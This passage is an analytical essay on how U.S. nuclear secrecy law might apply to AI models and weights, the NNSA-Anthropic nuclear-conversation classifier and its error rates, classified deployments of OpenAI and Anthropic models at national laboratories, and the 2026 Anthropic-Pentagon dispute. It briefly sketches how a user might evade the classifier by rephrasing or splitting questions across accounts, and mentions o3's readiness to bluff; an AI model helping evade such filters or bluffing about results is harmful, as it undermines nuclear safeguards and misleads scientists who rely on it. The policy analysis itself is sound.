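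The judge was plainly uncomfortable with the decision. Before issuing the injunction, he gave the parties until that afternoon to accept mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and journalists, chaired by a lawyer, but they did not agree. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin held a closed hearing on the magazine's request to lift the injunction. The government gave up the case after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing essentially the same information while the injunction was still in force. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The magazine published Morland's article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

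The injunction therefore stopped one magazine from publishing its article for about six months, and failed because other people could work out the same information. This is a reason to doubt that the same remedy would work against an AI model, which thousands of people may be able to question at once.

### Could a chatbot's answer be Restricted Data?

*AI “Born Secret”?*, by Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, applies the doctrine to AI. Zhang studies AI and law at Princeton University, where Henderson, a lawyer and computer scientist, is an assistant professor. They first argue that if a model explains how to build a nuclear bomb, its developer may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the explanation entirely from public sources. They think there is a high chance that a court would agree.

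The *Progressive* opinion partly supports them, because Warren held that a combination of partly public facts could be Restricted Data. But as Secrecy News observes, Morland's dispute was over information that the government had already produced and classified. A model that independently arrives at an existing weapons secret is in much the same position as Morland, while one that invents a new enrichment process is closer to SILEX, and the regulation would require the Secretary's signature.

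Language models can also write fluent, detailed technical explanations that are wrong. Warren stressed that Morland's account was accurate, and it is difficult to see how a design that cannot work would pose the "undue risk" that classification requires. So an answer's legal status may depend on whether it is correct, and only people who already know the secret can judge that with confidence.

### Could the weights be?

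Zhang and Henderson argue that an open-weight model might itself be born secret if its weights contain nuclear information that the public can retrieve. It would have become so during training, when the weights encoded the information. A closed model, which stays on the company's servers, might not be born secret if filters stop it from giving out secrets. In that case, only its outputs would be Restricted Data.

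The word "retrieve" is hard to apply to a secret that a model works out for itself. If a model has memorized a sensitive passage and repeats it when asked, its weights clearly contain the passage, and the ordinary classification rules can deal with that. But a model that has memorized nothing sensitive may be good enough at physics to derive the same information over several hours of calculation. In that case, it is unclear whether the weights are "data concerning" nuclear weapons or more like a physicist's expertise.

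Warren's example suggests the second answer. Taylor could calculate a bomb's power from the photograph in *Life*, but that did not make the photograph Restricted Data, and nobody proposed to classify Taylor himself. If the ability to derive a secret were enough, a physics textbook combined with a powerful computer would be Restricted Data too. The government would have to classify general scientific ability, and such a broad definition would not help it decide which models are dangerous.

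The counterargument is that a physicist cannot be copied. Taylor was one man, he needed time, and he could decide to keep quiet. An open model can give every user the same skill, and will continue to do so even if its developer later regrets releasing it. This is a good reason to restrict some models, but it concerns what a model can do, which is hard to fit into a law about information.

A workable test would probably be based on how much the user has to contribute. If a person with little training can get a correct and sensitive answer by asking a few plain questions, the weights can reasonably be said to reveal it, whereas a model that needs the user's expert judgment at every step is functioning more like a calculator. No statute or regulation draws this line, and it will keep shifting as AI agents that plan their own work need less and less from the user.

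The distinction between open and filtered models is also more relevant to the Act's offense of communicating Restricted Data than to whether the weights are classified. A filter reduces communication, but it does not change what is in the weights. If a weights file contains Restricted Data, the company's engineers, most of whom have no clearance, are holding that data even when the model is filtered. Zhang and Henderson's conclusion makes sense as a prediction that the government would leave a well-filtered model alone, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the weights would be unclassified.

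### What the developer has to know

The Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the country or to help a foreign nation. A company that releases a chatbot normally has no such intent, so any case would depend on what it had reason to believe.

Zhang and Henderson think this requirement may be easy to meet. They read Warren as more or less assuming that the publisher had reason to believe, once the government had shown that the information was harmful. They add that AI companies publicly discuss the nuclear risks of their models. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it was substantially closer to seeing real risks in this area. A prosecutor could quote such statements as evidence that the company knew of the risks.

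This conclusion seems hasty. Senior officials had telephoned and visited the editors of *The Progressive* and told them that a particular article contained Secret Restricted Data and that printing it would harm the country. A company that warns about future models in general has received no comparable notice about any particular answer. The company's position would change if officials told it about a specific weakness and it released the model anyway.

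If courts accepted general warnings as evidence, they would also discourage companies from testing their models and publishing their concerns, because companies that did so would be easier to prosecute than those that never tested.

### The First Amendment

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how far the Constitution would let the government restrict AI research and models. Mark and Scher favor controls on dangerous AI, which makes their doubts about some of those controls more persuasive.

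Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would lead to prior restraints, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 it could point to the known power of hydrogen bombs. That damage would be much harder to show for a paper on a better way to train models, because the harm depends on what other people build later. Mark and Scher also think that agencies would need a new law from Congress to set up such a classification system. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear information, so it gives officials no general power to classify computer science.

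Model weights probably receive less protection as speech than papers do. Mark and Scher base this on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an encryption program. A district court treated the program as speech, largely because its author was using it to communicate with other researchers. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only machines read. Weights resemble object code because engineers do not discuss the individual numbers in a model, whereas people do write, read and argue about training algorithms.

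The paper acknowledges a weakness in the analogy. Object code may run an elevator, but a language model produces language, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect its outputs as the user's speech. A judge might therefore rule that the government can restrict the file but not what people write with it, which would be an odd distinction because the file is mainly used for writing.

Restrictions on releasing a model may be easier to defend in court if the government uses a licensing system. Courts have accepted licenses that affect speech when the standards are clear, decisions are quick, applicants can go to court and the government has to justify a refusal. They have also let the government regulate software for what it does. In 2008, a district court let a prosecution go ahead against an engineer accused of unlawfully exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, despite his argument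 that code is speech. Because of such cases, a rule against releasing dangerous model weights is more likely to survive a legal challenge than one against publishing dangerous ideas.

*Progressive* is weak precedent for either side. A preliminary injunction requires only a finding that the government will probably win, so Warren never reached a final judgment on the merits. His decision does not bind other courts, and the appeal ended before a higher court could review it. Quist reports no other lawsuit against a private party that refused to comply. Part of the reason is that a public trial over a leak can expose more of the secret. Mark and Scher note that prosecutors often charge nuclear leaks under the Espionage Act instead. The doctrine has survived for decades mostly because no higher court has had to examine it.

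### How can a company know which answers are secret?

Whatever the courts would say, staff at a company that wants to obey the law cannot tell which answers are Restricted Data, because the classification guides that list what is secret are themselves restricted. Many of the guides are classified, and Part 1045 limits even the unclassified ones to people who need them.

Testing the model does not solve this, because an uncleared engineer who asks it dangerous questions has no authoritative way to know which answers are right. Public sources may be wrong, and people with access to the secrets are not allowed to confirm or correct them. If an answer is right, the engineer may have created Restricted Data on an ordinary computer.

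The company could ask the government, as *The Progressive* did when it sent in Morland's article for a technical check, but that precedent is not encouraging. Even a helpful official would have to be careful, because a precise list of forbidden answers would reveal the secrets. A very accurate filter creates a similar risk, because a patient user can learn where the secret is if a chatbot discusses nearly every aspect of a subject and refuses at exactly one point.

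### The classifier that NNSA and Anthropic built

NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, and Anthropic found a partial way around this. They began working together in April 2024, before the federal ban on the company in 2026. In a secure environment, NNSA staff spent a year "red teaming" Anthropic's Claude models, which means trying to make them give dangerous answers. They then drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let the company see it.

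Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. (It is unrelated to the derivative classifiers who review documents.) The list describes conversations, so the company could use it without learning which answers are secret. This design is sensible, but it means that a flag from the program does not show whether an answer is Restricted Data.

Anthropic had to protect its customers' privacy and could not show NNSA their conversations, so it generated artificial test prompts, some harmful and some harmless, based on examples from the agency. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, NNSA checked the results against the expected labels, and the company made improvements and repeated the process.

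Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96.2% accurate overall. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged no harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that the classifier labeled the other 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

If the only errors were misses, and misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts but 3.8% of all prompts, then about 73% of the 300 prompts must have been harmful, which is roughly 220 harmful prompts and 80 harmless ones. Finding no false alarms among 80 harmless prompts is a good start, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

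### Ten conversations in a million

Even a low rate of false alarms matters because real conversations are almost never dangerous. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000,000 chatbot conversations about nuclear subjects are dangerous. A classifier that catches 94.8% of the dangerous conversations will find nine or ten of them. If it also flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will produce about 10,000 false flags. The conversation counts are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a classifier looks for something rare.

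| False alarm rate | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | about 1 in 3,900 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | about 10 | about 1 in 2 |

Accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time and would miss all ten. For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 300,000 harmless test prompts with no false alarms.

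The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East and nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, correctly labeled them harmless. Adding a second check is the right way to use a classifier for rare events. If the check removed 99% of the 10,000 false flags, people could read the remaining 100 or so. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know that it was running. The company has not published the false alarm rate on real traffic, which would be the most useful figure.

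A false flag does little harm if it only leads to a quiet second check. If it blocks the answer, it mostly harms people who discuss nuclear subjects for a living. A reactor engineer at a national laboratory might trigger a false flag every week.

The missed conversations are harder to assess. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of getting through, someone who kept rephrasing a question would have even odds of success after 13 tries. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a dozen flags from one account ought to attract attention. A more careful person could split the question into harmless-looking parts and spread them over several accounts. Classification by compilation exists for this kind of problem, but a program that reads one conversation at a time is unlikely to notice it.

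Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a more basic objection in a 2025 interview with *Wired*. She argued that if NNSA tested a model that had never been trained on sensitive nuclear material, a reassuring result might mean only that the model lacked the knowledge, and would not show that the testers' questions were thorough. A classifier built on such a result and common nuclear knowledge, she said, would fall well short of a real safeguard. She also questioned whether largely unregulated companies should get access to sensitive national security information. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, aims to build protections before a risk arrives.

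Khlaaf is right that a weak model cannot show whether a test is any good. Outsiders also cannot see the indicators, so they have to take their quality on trust. But she assumes that the danger comes mainly from sensitive training data. Morland had no such data, and neither did John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976. A model that reasons well could also work out a design from public information. Anthropic's reply is a reasonable defense of starting early, but it does not show whether the classifier works against a determined expert.

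### Checking open models before release

This kind of classifier protects only models that stay on a company's servers. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the classifier, so the government's last good chance to check it is before release. Zhang and Henderson want federal officials to publish clear thresholds for when a model raises questions under the Atomic Energy Act, and to tell developers how to test whether a model meets them. They consider this most urgent for open models. Large companies can talk to officials privately, but small ones may not know which officials to contact.

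States may be unable to fill the gap. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties involving nuclear and other weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue that the federal Act may override such laws where they cover nuclear information, because it has no clause preserving the states' powers.

In June 2026 President Trump instead ordered a voluntary system in which companies give officials access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. By September the White House had finished the framework but not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell what standards it sets. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the framework also left out open-weight models, although officials told companies in August that they were considering adding them.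 The exemption is hard to defend on nuclear grounds because open-weight models, unlike other models, cannot be withdrawn after release.

The laboratories are better placed than companies to do this testing. They have cleared weapons scientists, derivative classifiers and computers approved for Restricted Data, so their staff can lawfully ask a model dangerous questions and judge its answers. Before the department releases an open model for physics or materials science, it could have such a team try to get secrets out of it on a classified machine. The test could not prove that the model reveals no secrets, but the team would recognize any that appeared in its answers.

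## Running commercial AI models on classified computers

A weapons laboratory must use a classified computer to test a model on nuclear secrets or apply it to weapons work. Companies normally keep their best models on their own servers and give customers access over the internet, but classified networks are not connected to it. The laboratory therefore has to bring the model in as a file or use a cloud that the vendor has built for secret work. In either case, a government official has to accept the risk of running the model.

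### From contract to first prompt

The laboratory first needs an agreement with the company, which has to hand over a copy of the model's weights, probably its most valuable trade secret. The agreement sets out what the laboratory may use the model for, who fixes it when it breaks, and whether the company will supply newer versions. In 2026, a dispute over terms on permitted uses led the president to order a company out of federal work.

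Staff usually carry the weights onto an isolated network on an encrypted drive. Before loading the file, they can compare it with a digital fingerprint from the company to see whether anybody altered it on the way. They also scan it for malicious code, because some common formats for weights can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. These checks are good at catching tampering in transit, but they don't show what the company trained the model to do. The chat interface and any document-search tool have to come in by the same route, so if an installation fails because a component is missing, staff can't download it.

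Next, the system needs an authorization to operate, in which a named official accepts in writing the risk of running it with a given kind of data. The official bases this decision on a security plan, which describes the system and its boundaries, and an assessor's report on which protections work and which weaknesses remain. After the official signs, the laboratory must keep monitoring the system and report significant changes.

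This procedure suits computers better than models. An assessor can test whether passwords, encryption and access limits work, but nobody can read a weights file and list what the model will do, so the official mostly approves the computer around the model. A new version of the model may behave quite differently without requiring any change to the security plan. If the official treats it as a routine software update, scientists get it quickly, but nobody has examined the most important change, which is in the model's behavior. If every version needs a full assessment, the laboratory will always be using an older one. A sensible compromise would be to require each new version to pass a fixed set of behavior tests on the classified machine before scientists can use it.

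AI agents need closer attention than chatbots because they open files and run programs. An agent should have no more access than the person using it, but enforcing this limit takes careful work when the agent passes tasks to other software.

Most of the company's engineers will not have the clearance to log in, so when the model malfunctions they may have to advise laboratory staff without seeing the prompt that caused the problem. The system logs prompts and answers under each user's name so that security staff can investigate misuse. These logs also stay on the classified system, so the company loses the feedback it would normally use to find faults.

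A scientist who wants to move a plot or a short piece of code from a classified computer to an unclassified one needs to have it reviewed first. The usual rules on publishing information that may be Restricted Data still apply.

### FedRAMP, Impact Level 6 and Restricted Data

Approval for one grade of data does not carry over to the next.

| Approval | Who grants it | Most sensitive data it covers |
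|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | The agency using the service, relying on a shared federal assessment | Sensitive unclassified information |
| Impact Level 6 | The Defense Department | National security information up to Secret |
| Authorization for Secret Restricted Data | The Department of Energy, through NNSA for the weapons laboratories | Nuclear weapons information up to Secret |

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies reuse one assessment of a cloud service instead of each starting from scratch. Its strictest level, High, covers only unclassified work. When the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, made a deal for Anthropic's Claude, it described the government version as supporting FedRAMP High and "sensitive unclassified work" (GSA, 2025).

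Laboratories have their own services at this level and below. Sandia introduced SandiaAI Chat in May 2024, the first such tool for employees in the nuclear weapons complex, and allowed sensitive unclassified questions (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025). Berkeley is more restrictive. Berkeley Lab's *About the CBorg AI Portal* allows researchers to put unpublished results into the laboratory's AI portal, but its *Cloud Provider Terms of Service* states that the portal is not cleared for CUI.

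Impact Level 6 is the Defense Department's category for cloud services that hold Secret information. Approval at this level is not enough for Secret Restricted Data, because the Atomic Energy Act puts the Department of Energy in charge of Restricted Data and a Defense Department official can accept risks only to his or her own department's information. The Department of Energy also normally requires a Q clearance, roughly equivalent to Top Secret, for access to Secret Restricted Data. An administrator with an ordinary Secret clearance could therefore run an Impact Level 6 cloud without being allowed to see a Secret weapon design.

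### OpenAI's models on Venado

On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's o-series models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. These "reasoning models" work through a problem in steps before they answer. OpenAI planned to work with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model", according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*. Venado would move to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it.

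Seven months later, on August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado on the classified network. Scientists would use the model for national security work such as studying how plutonium ages. That was quick for a government computing project, but the laboratory already had the computer. Venado began operating in 2024, with 2,560 chips that combine a processor with an AI accelerator, and the laboratory had always planned to move it to a secure network.

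The best-known detail of the installation, that armed guards accompanied the weights, comes from Joshua Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published on April 2, 2026, after he visited Los Alamos that January. Keating writes that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. He was not there at the time and does not say who told him. Neither of the laboratory's 2025 announcements mentions briefcases or guards. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a post by van der Weij on the forum LessWrong, repeats the story by quoting Keating's article and adds no second source.

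The story is believable, because Keating had access to the people who run the machine, and someone has to carry a file into a closed network. But it rests on one reporter's account from eight months after the event. The dates also don't quite match. Keating writes that Venado moved to the secure network in August, while the laboratory announced that month that it had moved "earlier this year". If Keating is right, the weights arrived before the machine held weapons data, and the guards were there to protect OpenAI's property rather than the government's secrets.

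Scientists use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use a chatbot. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Keating that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on the model. A year into the partnership, the laboratory reported that use had increased.

Moving Venado also cut off a number of open research projects that had been running on it. According to Keating, this was a big reason for building two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. In Venado's first year, researchers had used it to study materials, disease treatment and the reliability of the electricity grid. Researchers can still do unclassified science on a classified network, but uncleared collaborators cannot log in and every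 result needs a review before it leaves the network.

### NNSA's classified cloud

NNSA has taken a different approach with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company. In January 2026 it began a $10 million pilot called the AWS Genesis Demonstrator, part of a $30 million contract due to run until 2027. NNSA's weapons office provided the money, and the pilot was meant to test basic AI ideas quickly "within a secure, classified cloud environment", according to a spokesperson quoted in FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*.

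On June 30, NNSA announced its cloud for Secret Restricted Data, the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" for such data. The term appears to mean that one approval covers the whole weapons complex, so each laboratory or factory doesn't have to approve the cloud separately. Since the pilot came five months earlier, it presumably had a narrower approval or used less sensitive data.

The cloud will host NNSA's first work for the Genesis Mission. NNSA also plans to use it for simulation, data analysis and product development, and to let the laboratories that design weapons share tools with the plants that make them. Sharing tools could keep designers and manufacturers from working from different versions of a part's model, which can easily happen when each keeps a separate copy.

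Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, explained the choice at an AWS conference on the day of the announcement. For 30 years his agency had been a leading customer for the world's fastest computers, but companies now spend far more on AI than the government does. He said procurement cycles of five to seven years were now too long for the agency, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. He compared AI to a river, with industry in the fastest current and organizations that build their own separate systems drifting toward the bank.

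### Own machine or vendor's cloud?

Williams is right about procurement, but Venado shows that a laboratory can also get a recent model onto its own machine within months, so the choice depends on more than speed.

Renting cloud computers is cheaper for intermittent work, but a laboratory that needs a machine continuously will usually spend less by owning it. A supercomputer can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Keating reports that its useful life has fallen from five or six years to between three and five. If a laboratory buys a machine for $200 million, shortening its life from six years to four raises the yearly cost from about $33 million to $50 million, before electricity and staff. A cloud customer does not have to replace old chips, but pays rent for as long as the work continues. Weapons simulations run continuously and need a lot of computing power, so the laboratories would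 be unwise to give up their own machines to save money. NNSA's $30 million contract is little help in comparing the costs of renting and owning, because it bought an early trial rather than a supercomputer's worth of capacity.

The cloud should be quicker to update. AWS can replace hardware and install new software for every site at once, while a laboratory has to arrange each delivery to its own machine. A classified cloud is also isolated, so someone still has to approve new weights and transfer them into it, but the cloud saves time mainly because this is done once for all sites.

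A shared cloud also concentrates risk. NNSA wants it to connect sites that are far apart, so a flaw or a dishonest administrator could expose more than one laboratory's work. Internal boundaries limit the damage if they hold. But a single expert team can repair a flaw everywhere in a day, which is hard to do across a dozen separately managed systems. According to Keating, Los Alamos still keeps some nuclear data on tapes off any accessible network. This seems a good precaution for the most sensitive records, whatever NNSA does with the rest.

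Laboratories depend on vendors in different ways. Los Alamos has the o3 weights on its own machine, so OpenAI cannot switch the model off remotely. But the lab still depends on OpenAI for the next model, and on their agreement for the right to keep using this one. A cloud can offer several companies' models, which makes any one of them easier to replace, but replacing the cloud would mean moving years of data and software. AWS is making itself harder to leave. On the day of NNSA's announcement, it also opened a Secret cloud to contractors and offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, as Konkel reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026).

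### The order to stop using Anthropic

On July 9, 2025, Anthropic announced in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise use* (2025) that Livermore was extending Claude from a pilot to its entire staff of about 10,000, for research that included nuclear deterrence, energy and materials science. This was a commercial online service for unclassified work. Other laboratories were also adopting Claude. In February 2026, a Brookhaven physicist who had used up a free Claude allowance asked colleagues about a paid plan. A reply on BNL's mailing list (2026) said the laboratory had approved Claude for Government and expected to offer it in March.

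On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Most had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon had six months to remove it from military systems, according to O'Brien and Toropin in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a "supply chain risk". The government usually applies this label to foreign adversaries, and it can prevent military contractors from using a company's products.

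Anthropic wanted to keep terms in its Pentagon contract that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it did not intend to do either, but insisted that AI companies permit "all lawful purposes", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). It argued that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. Anthropic replied that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, and that the compromise wording would have let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards whenever it liked.

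Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced soon afterwards that the company would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. According to Salem in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026), he said the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance. If he described it accurately, the quarrel with Anthropic may have been less over the two uses than over who would have final authority over them.

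The government's argument is strongest for weapons in the field, where a model's refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed. It also has some force at a weapons laboratory, because a model trained to avoid questions about nuclear weapons would be of little help to people who design them. The argument is much weaker for a chemist at Berkeley summarizing papers, but the president's order applied to both the chemist and the weapons designers.

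Little public information exists about what the laboratories lost. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that both Livermore and Berkeley were using Claude when the order came. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology, but did not list anything that had stopped. The State Department's experience gives some idea of what an agency can lose in a sudden change. TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available* reported that the department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 in its internal chatbot, which left the chatbot with information only up to May 2024.

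The department's review also covered its nuclear-risk work with the company, including the classifier for nuclear conversations. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA, but it would have no authorized way to learn whether a new model reveals real secrets. The government would also know less about a leading company's models. In 2024, President Biden had told the Department of Energy and other agencies to carry out AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

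### What the courts decided

The order was in force for 27 days, until a federal court in California paused it on March 26. GSA then restored Anthropic's products to its purchasing lists. By July, Berkeley's portal offered Claude through Google and Amazon, alongside other companies' models. A portal like this makes losing a vendor less disruptive, because scientists can switch to another model without learning a new system.

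In August the same court ruled that the Pentagon's designation was unlawful retaliation against Anthropic, as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The court later issued a permanent injunction. But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and on September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the appeals court held that the government did not have to show that Anthropic meant harm, and that a supplier can be a risk if it might limit functions the government considers necessary.

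Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

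At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) pointed out that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The national laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, so they can probably use Claude for most of their work. They also do projects for the Pentagon, and would be wise to assume that the restriction applies to those. A laboratory may therefore need to check who is paying for a project before its scientists choose a chatbot.

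The appeals court's reasoning also matters for models on isolated machines. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court still found a risk because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The point about training is technically sound, because isolating a model prevents its maker from interfering later but doesn't remove anything the maker trained into it. The same is true of o3 on Venado and every other commercial model, so this legal test gives officials wide discretion over which companies to exclude.

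### What isolation costs and what it cannot guarantee

An isolated model becomes outdated because its training data stops at a fixed date and it cannot search the web. A plutonium scientist who wants to use it to assess last week's paper has to get someone to copy the paper in. Laboratories can import journals in bulk, which gives the model access to newer research but does not improve its reasoning.

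Publication is the harder problem for scientists, especially young ones who need papers to get their next job. If a model on a classified machine suggests a new alloy, the scientist has to get the result through a review even when the suggestion involves no secrets, and may have to leave out the weapons data that made it convincing. Other groups cannot repeat the work if it depends on a model and records they are not allowed to see. For an idea that needs no classified data, it makes more sense to start on an open machine and move to the classified one only when the work requires it.

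Even perfect isolation would not stop a cleared employee from asking for information outside their job, or from memorizing an answer and walking out with it. It also would not make the answers correct. A commenter on van der Weij's post worried more about o3's readiness to bluff than about it taking over a weapons laboratory, and hoped that scientists used it only for tasks they could check. The concern is fair because classification leaves fewer people able to spot a mistake.

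Isolation is rarely perfect. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had reached machines with no internet connection at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, most likely on removable drives. Weights and updates enter a classified network in much the same way. Operators can also be wrong about whether a connection exists. In 2026, a setup mistake gave some AI models internet access during security tests that were supposed to be isolated. A laboratory should therefore test the isolation by trying to send harmless data out, both before it loads the weights and after every change to the network.

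## Training on restricted data without releasing it

The data that would most improve a scientific model are usually spread across laboratories, companies and universities. Classification, export rules or contracts may forbid anyone to move or combine them, and the supercomputers that could train on them are often at other sites. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes the obvious response, which is to move the model to the data. The files then stay where they are, but the trained model may retain some of their contents when it leaves the site.

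### What the Genesis platform has opened

The Genesis Mission plans for most data to stay where they are. The American Science Cloud, which the Department of Energy (DOE) launched in October 2025, is the open-science layer of the mission's platform. It is meant to link laboratories and user facilities that have required dozens of separate logins, according to Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission’s American Science Cloud Advances Innovation*. The cloud's *Data Catalog* records where each dataset is and how to reach it, and data owners manage their own entries. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, provides petabytes of storage. Its holdings include measured and simulated data from an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, according to AZoM's *American Science Cloud Accelerates Discovery Across Disciplines Using Advanced AI Techniques*.

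The system for sorting data by security level is still rough. Dana Grisham of Sandia, who co-leads the mission's data team, presented a plan in May 2026 with green, yellow and red security zones, but did not define the colors. Under the plan in Grisham's *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* (2026), each data owner keeps control of access and signs a "data contract" to take part. *Data Governance as an Operational Enabler* (2026), by the consultant Rob King, describes a simpler system in which science data fall into internal, public and restricted tiers and are open where possible, while weapons data go only to cleared collaborators.

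Each dataset is supposed to get a "data card", a short structured description that both people and software can read. According to *ModCon Metadata and Datacards* (McSpadden, 2026), the card must state any access limits, the dataset's export-control status, and whether the owner permits training. The license is optional, but it seems it should be required for outside users, because a company that wants to sell a model needs to know the license before it trains. Each card also describes only one dataset, so a team can't tell from a hundred cards that each permit training whether it may combine the hundred datasets. Grisham lists both data-use agreements and the effects of aggregation among the problems still to solve.

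So far, only first-phase Genesis project teams with approval for the system's model gateway can use it, according to the American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In a *Webinar Q&A* from the cloud's first months, its team promised to support work on data from open to sensitive within 12 months. DOE is still developing ways to decide how to share the data that the mission produces, according to its *Prepare for Data Preservation and Sharing*. Until it has them, teams have to go through their own institutions' export control and security checks before anything leaves the project. DOE also reminds teams that permission to use a model is separate from permission to give it data.

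Much unclassified material is still restricted. *Handling/Access Restriction Markings for Controlled Unclassified Information in STI Products*, from OSTI, the department's office for scientific publications, lists export-controlled information, companies' proprietary data, results of joint research agreements with industry, small-business research, naval reactor information and several other categories. Berkeley Lab expects to share its information freely but still restricts proprietary and export-controlled data, according to its *Controlled and Prohibited Information Categories* (2021).

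The public may get a model trained on some datasets but not the datasets themselves. DOE says its open models will come with weights, a technical report and demonstration material, but does not list the training data. The laboratory material behind Genesis-Science-1 must at least pass release review first. A model trained on data that DOE would never release needs other protection, and laboratories have four main methods for this.

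### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a computer system where approved people can work on restricted data but cannot freely take anything out. The laboratory checks and trains the users, copies the graded dataset into the enclave, and lets them run their code there. Staff then review anything the users want to remove, such as a graph or a trained model, and only results that pass can leave.

The San Diego Supercomputer Center runs an enclave of this kind for controlled unclassified information (CUI). Its acceptable-use policy, the *TSCC NIST AUP*, requires CUI to stay inside the enclave at all times. Each user needs a sponsor, the required training and two-factor authentication. Information may leave by an approved route once its CUI controls have been lifted.

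Most open supercomputers are not set up like this. The *Data Security Policy* of the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado forbids export-controlled data on the lab's shared machines and requires users to keep all project data in the lowest of three risk categories. A team with even one export-controlled file has to leave it out or take the whole project elsewhere.

Enclaves fail in two ways that matter for AI. First, they keep datasets apart. If a company's alloy data are in one enclave and a laboratory's radiation measurements are in another, nobody can train on both unless one owner lets its data move. Second, the review of results before they leave the enclave works for a graph or a table of averages but not for a file of model weights. An enclave protects the training data very well until that review, but it offers little help in deciding whether to release the weights.

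AI agents make it harder to review results before they leave an enclave. A person may take out a few dozen results a year, while an agent could request thousands a day, each harmless on its own. Grisham lists the difference between human and agent access as one of the mission's open problems. Limiting the total number of results per project would be a crude but useful start.

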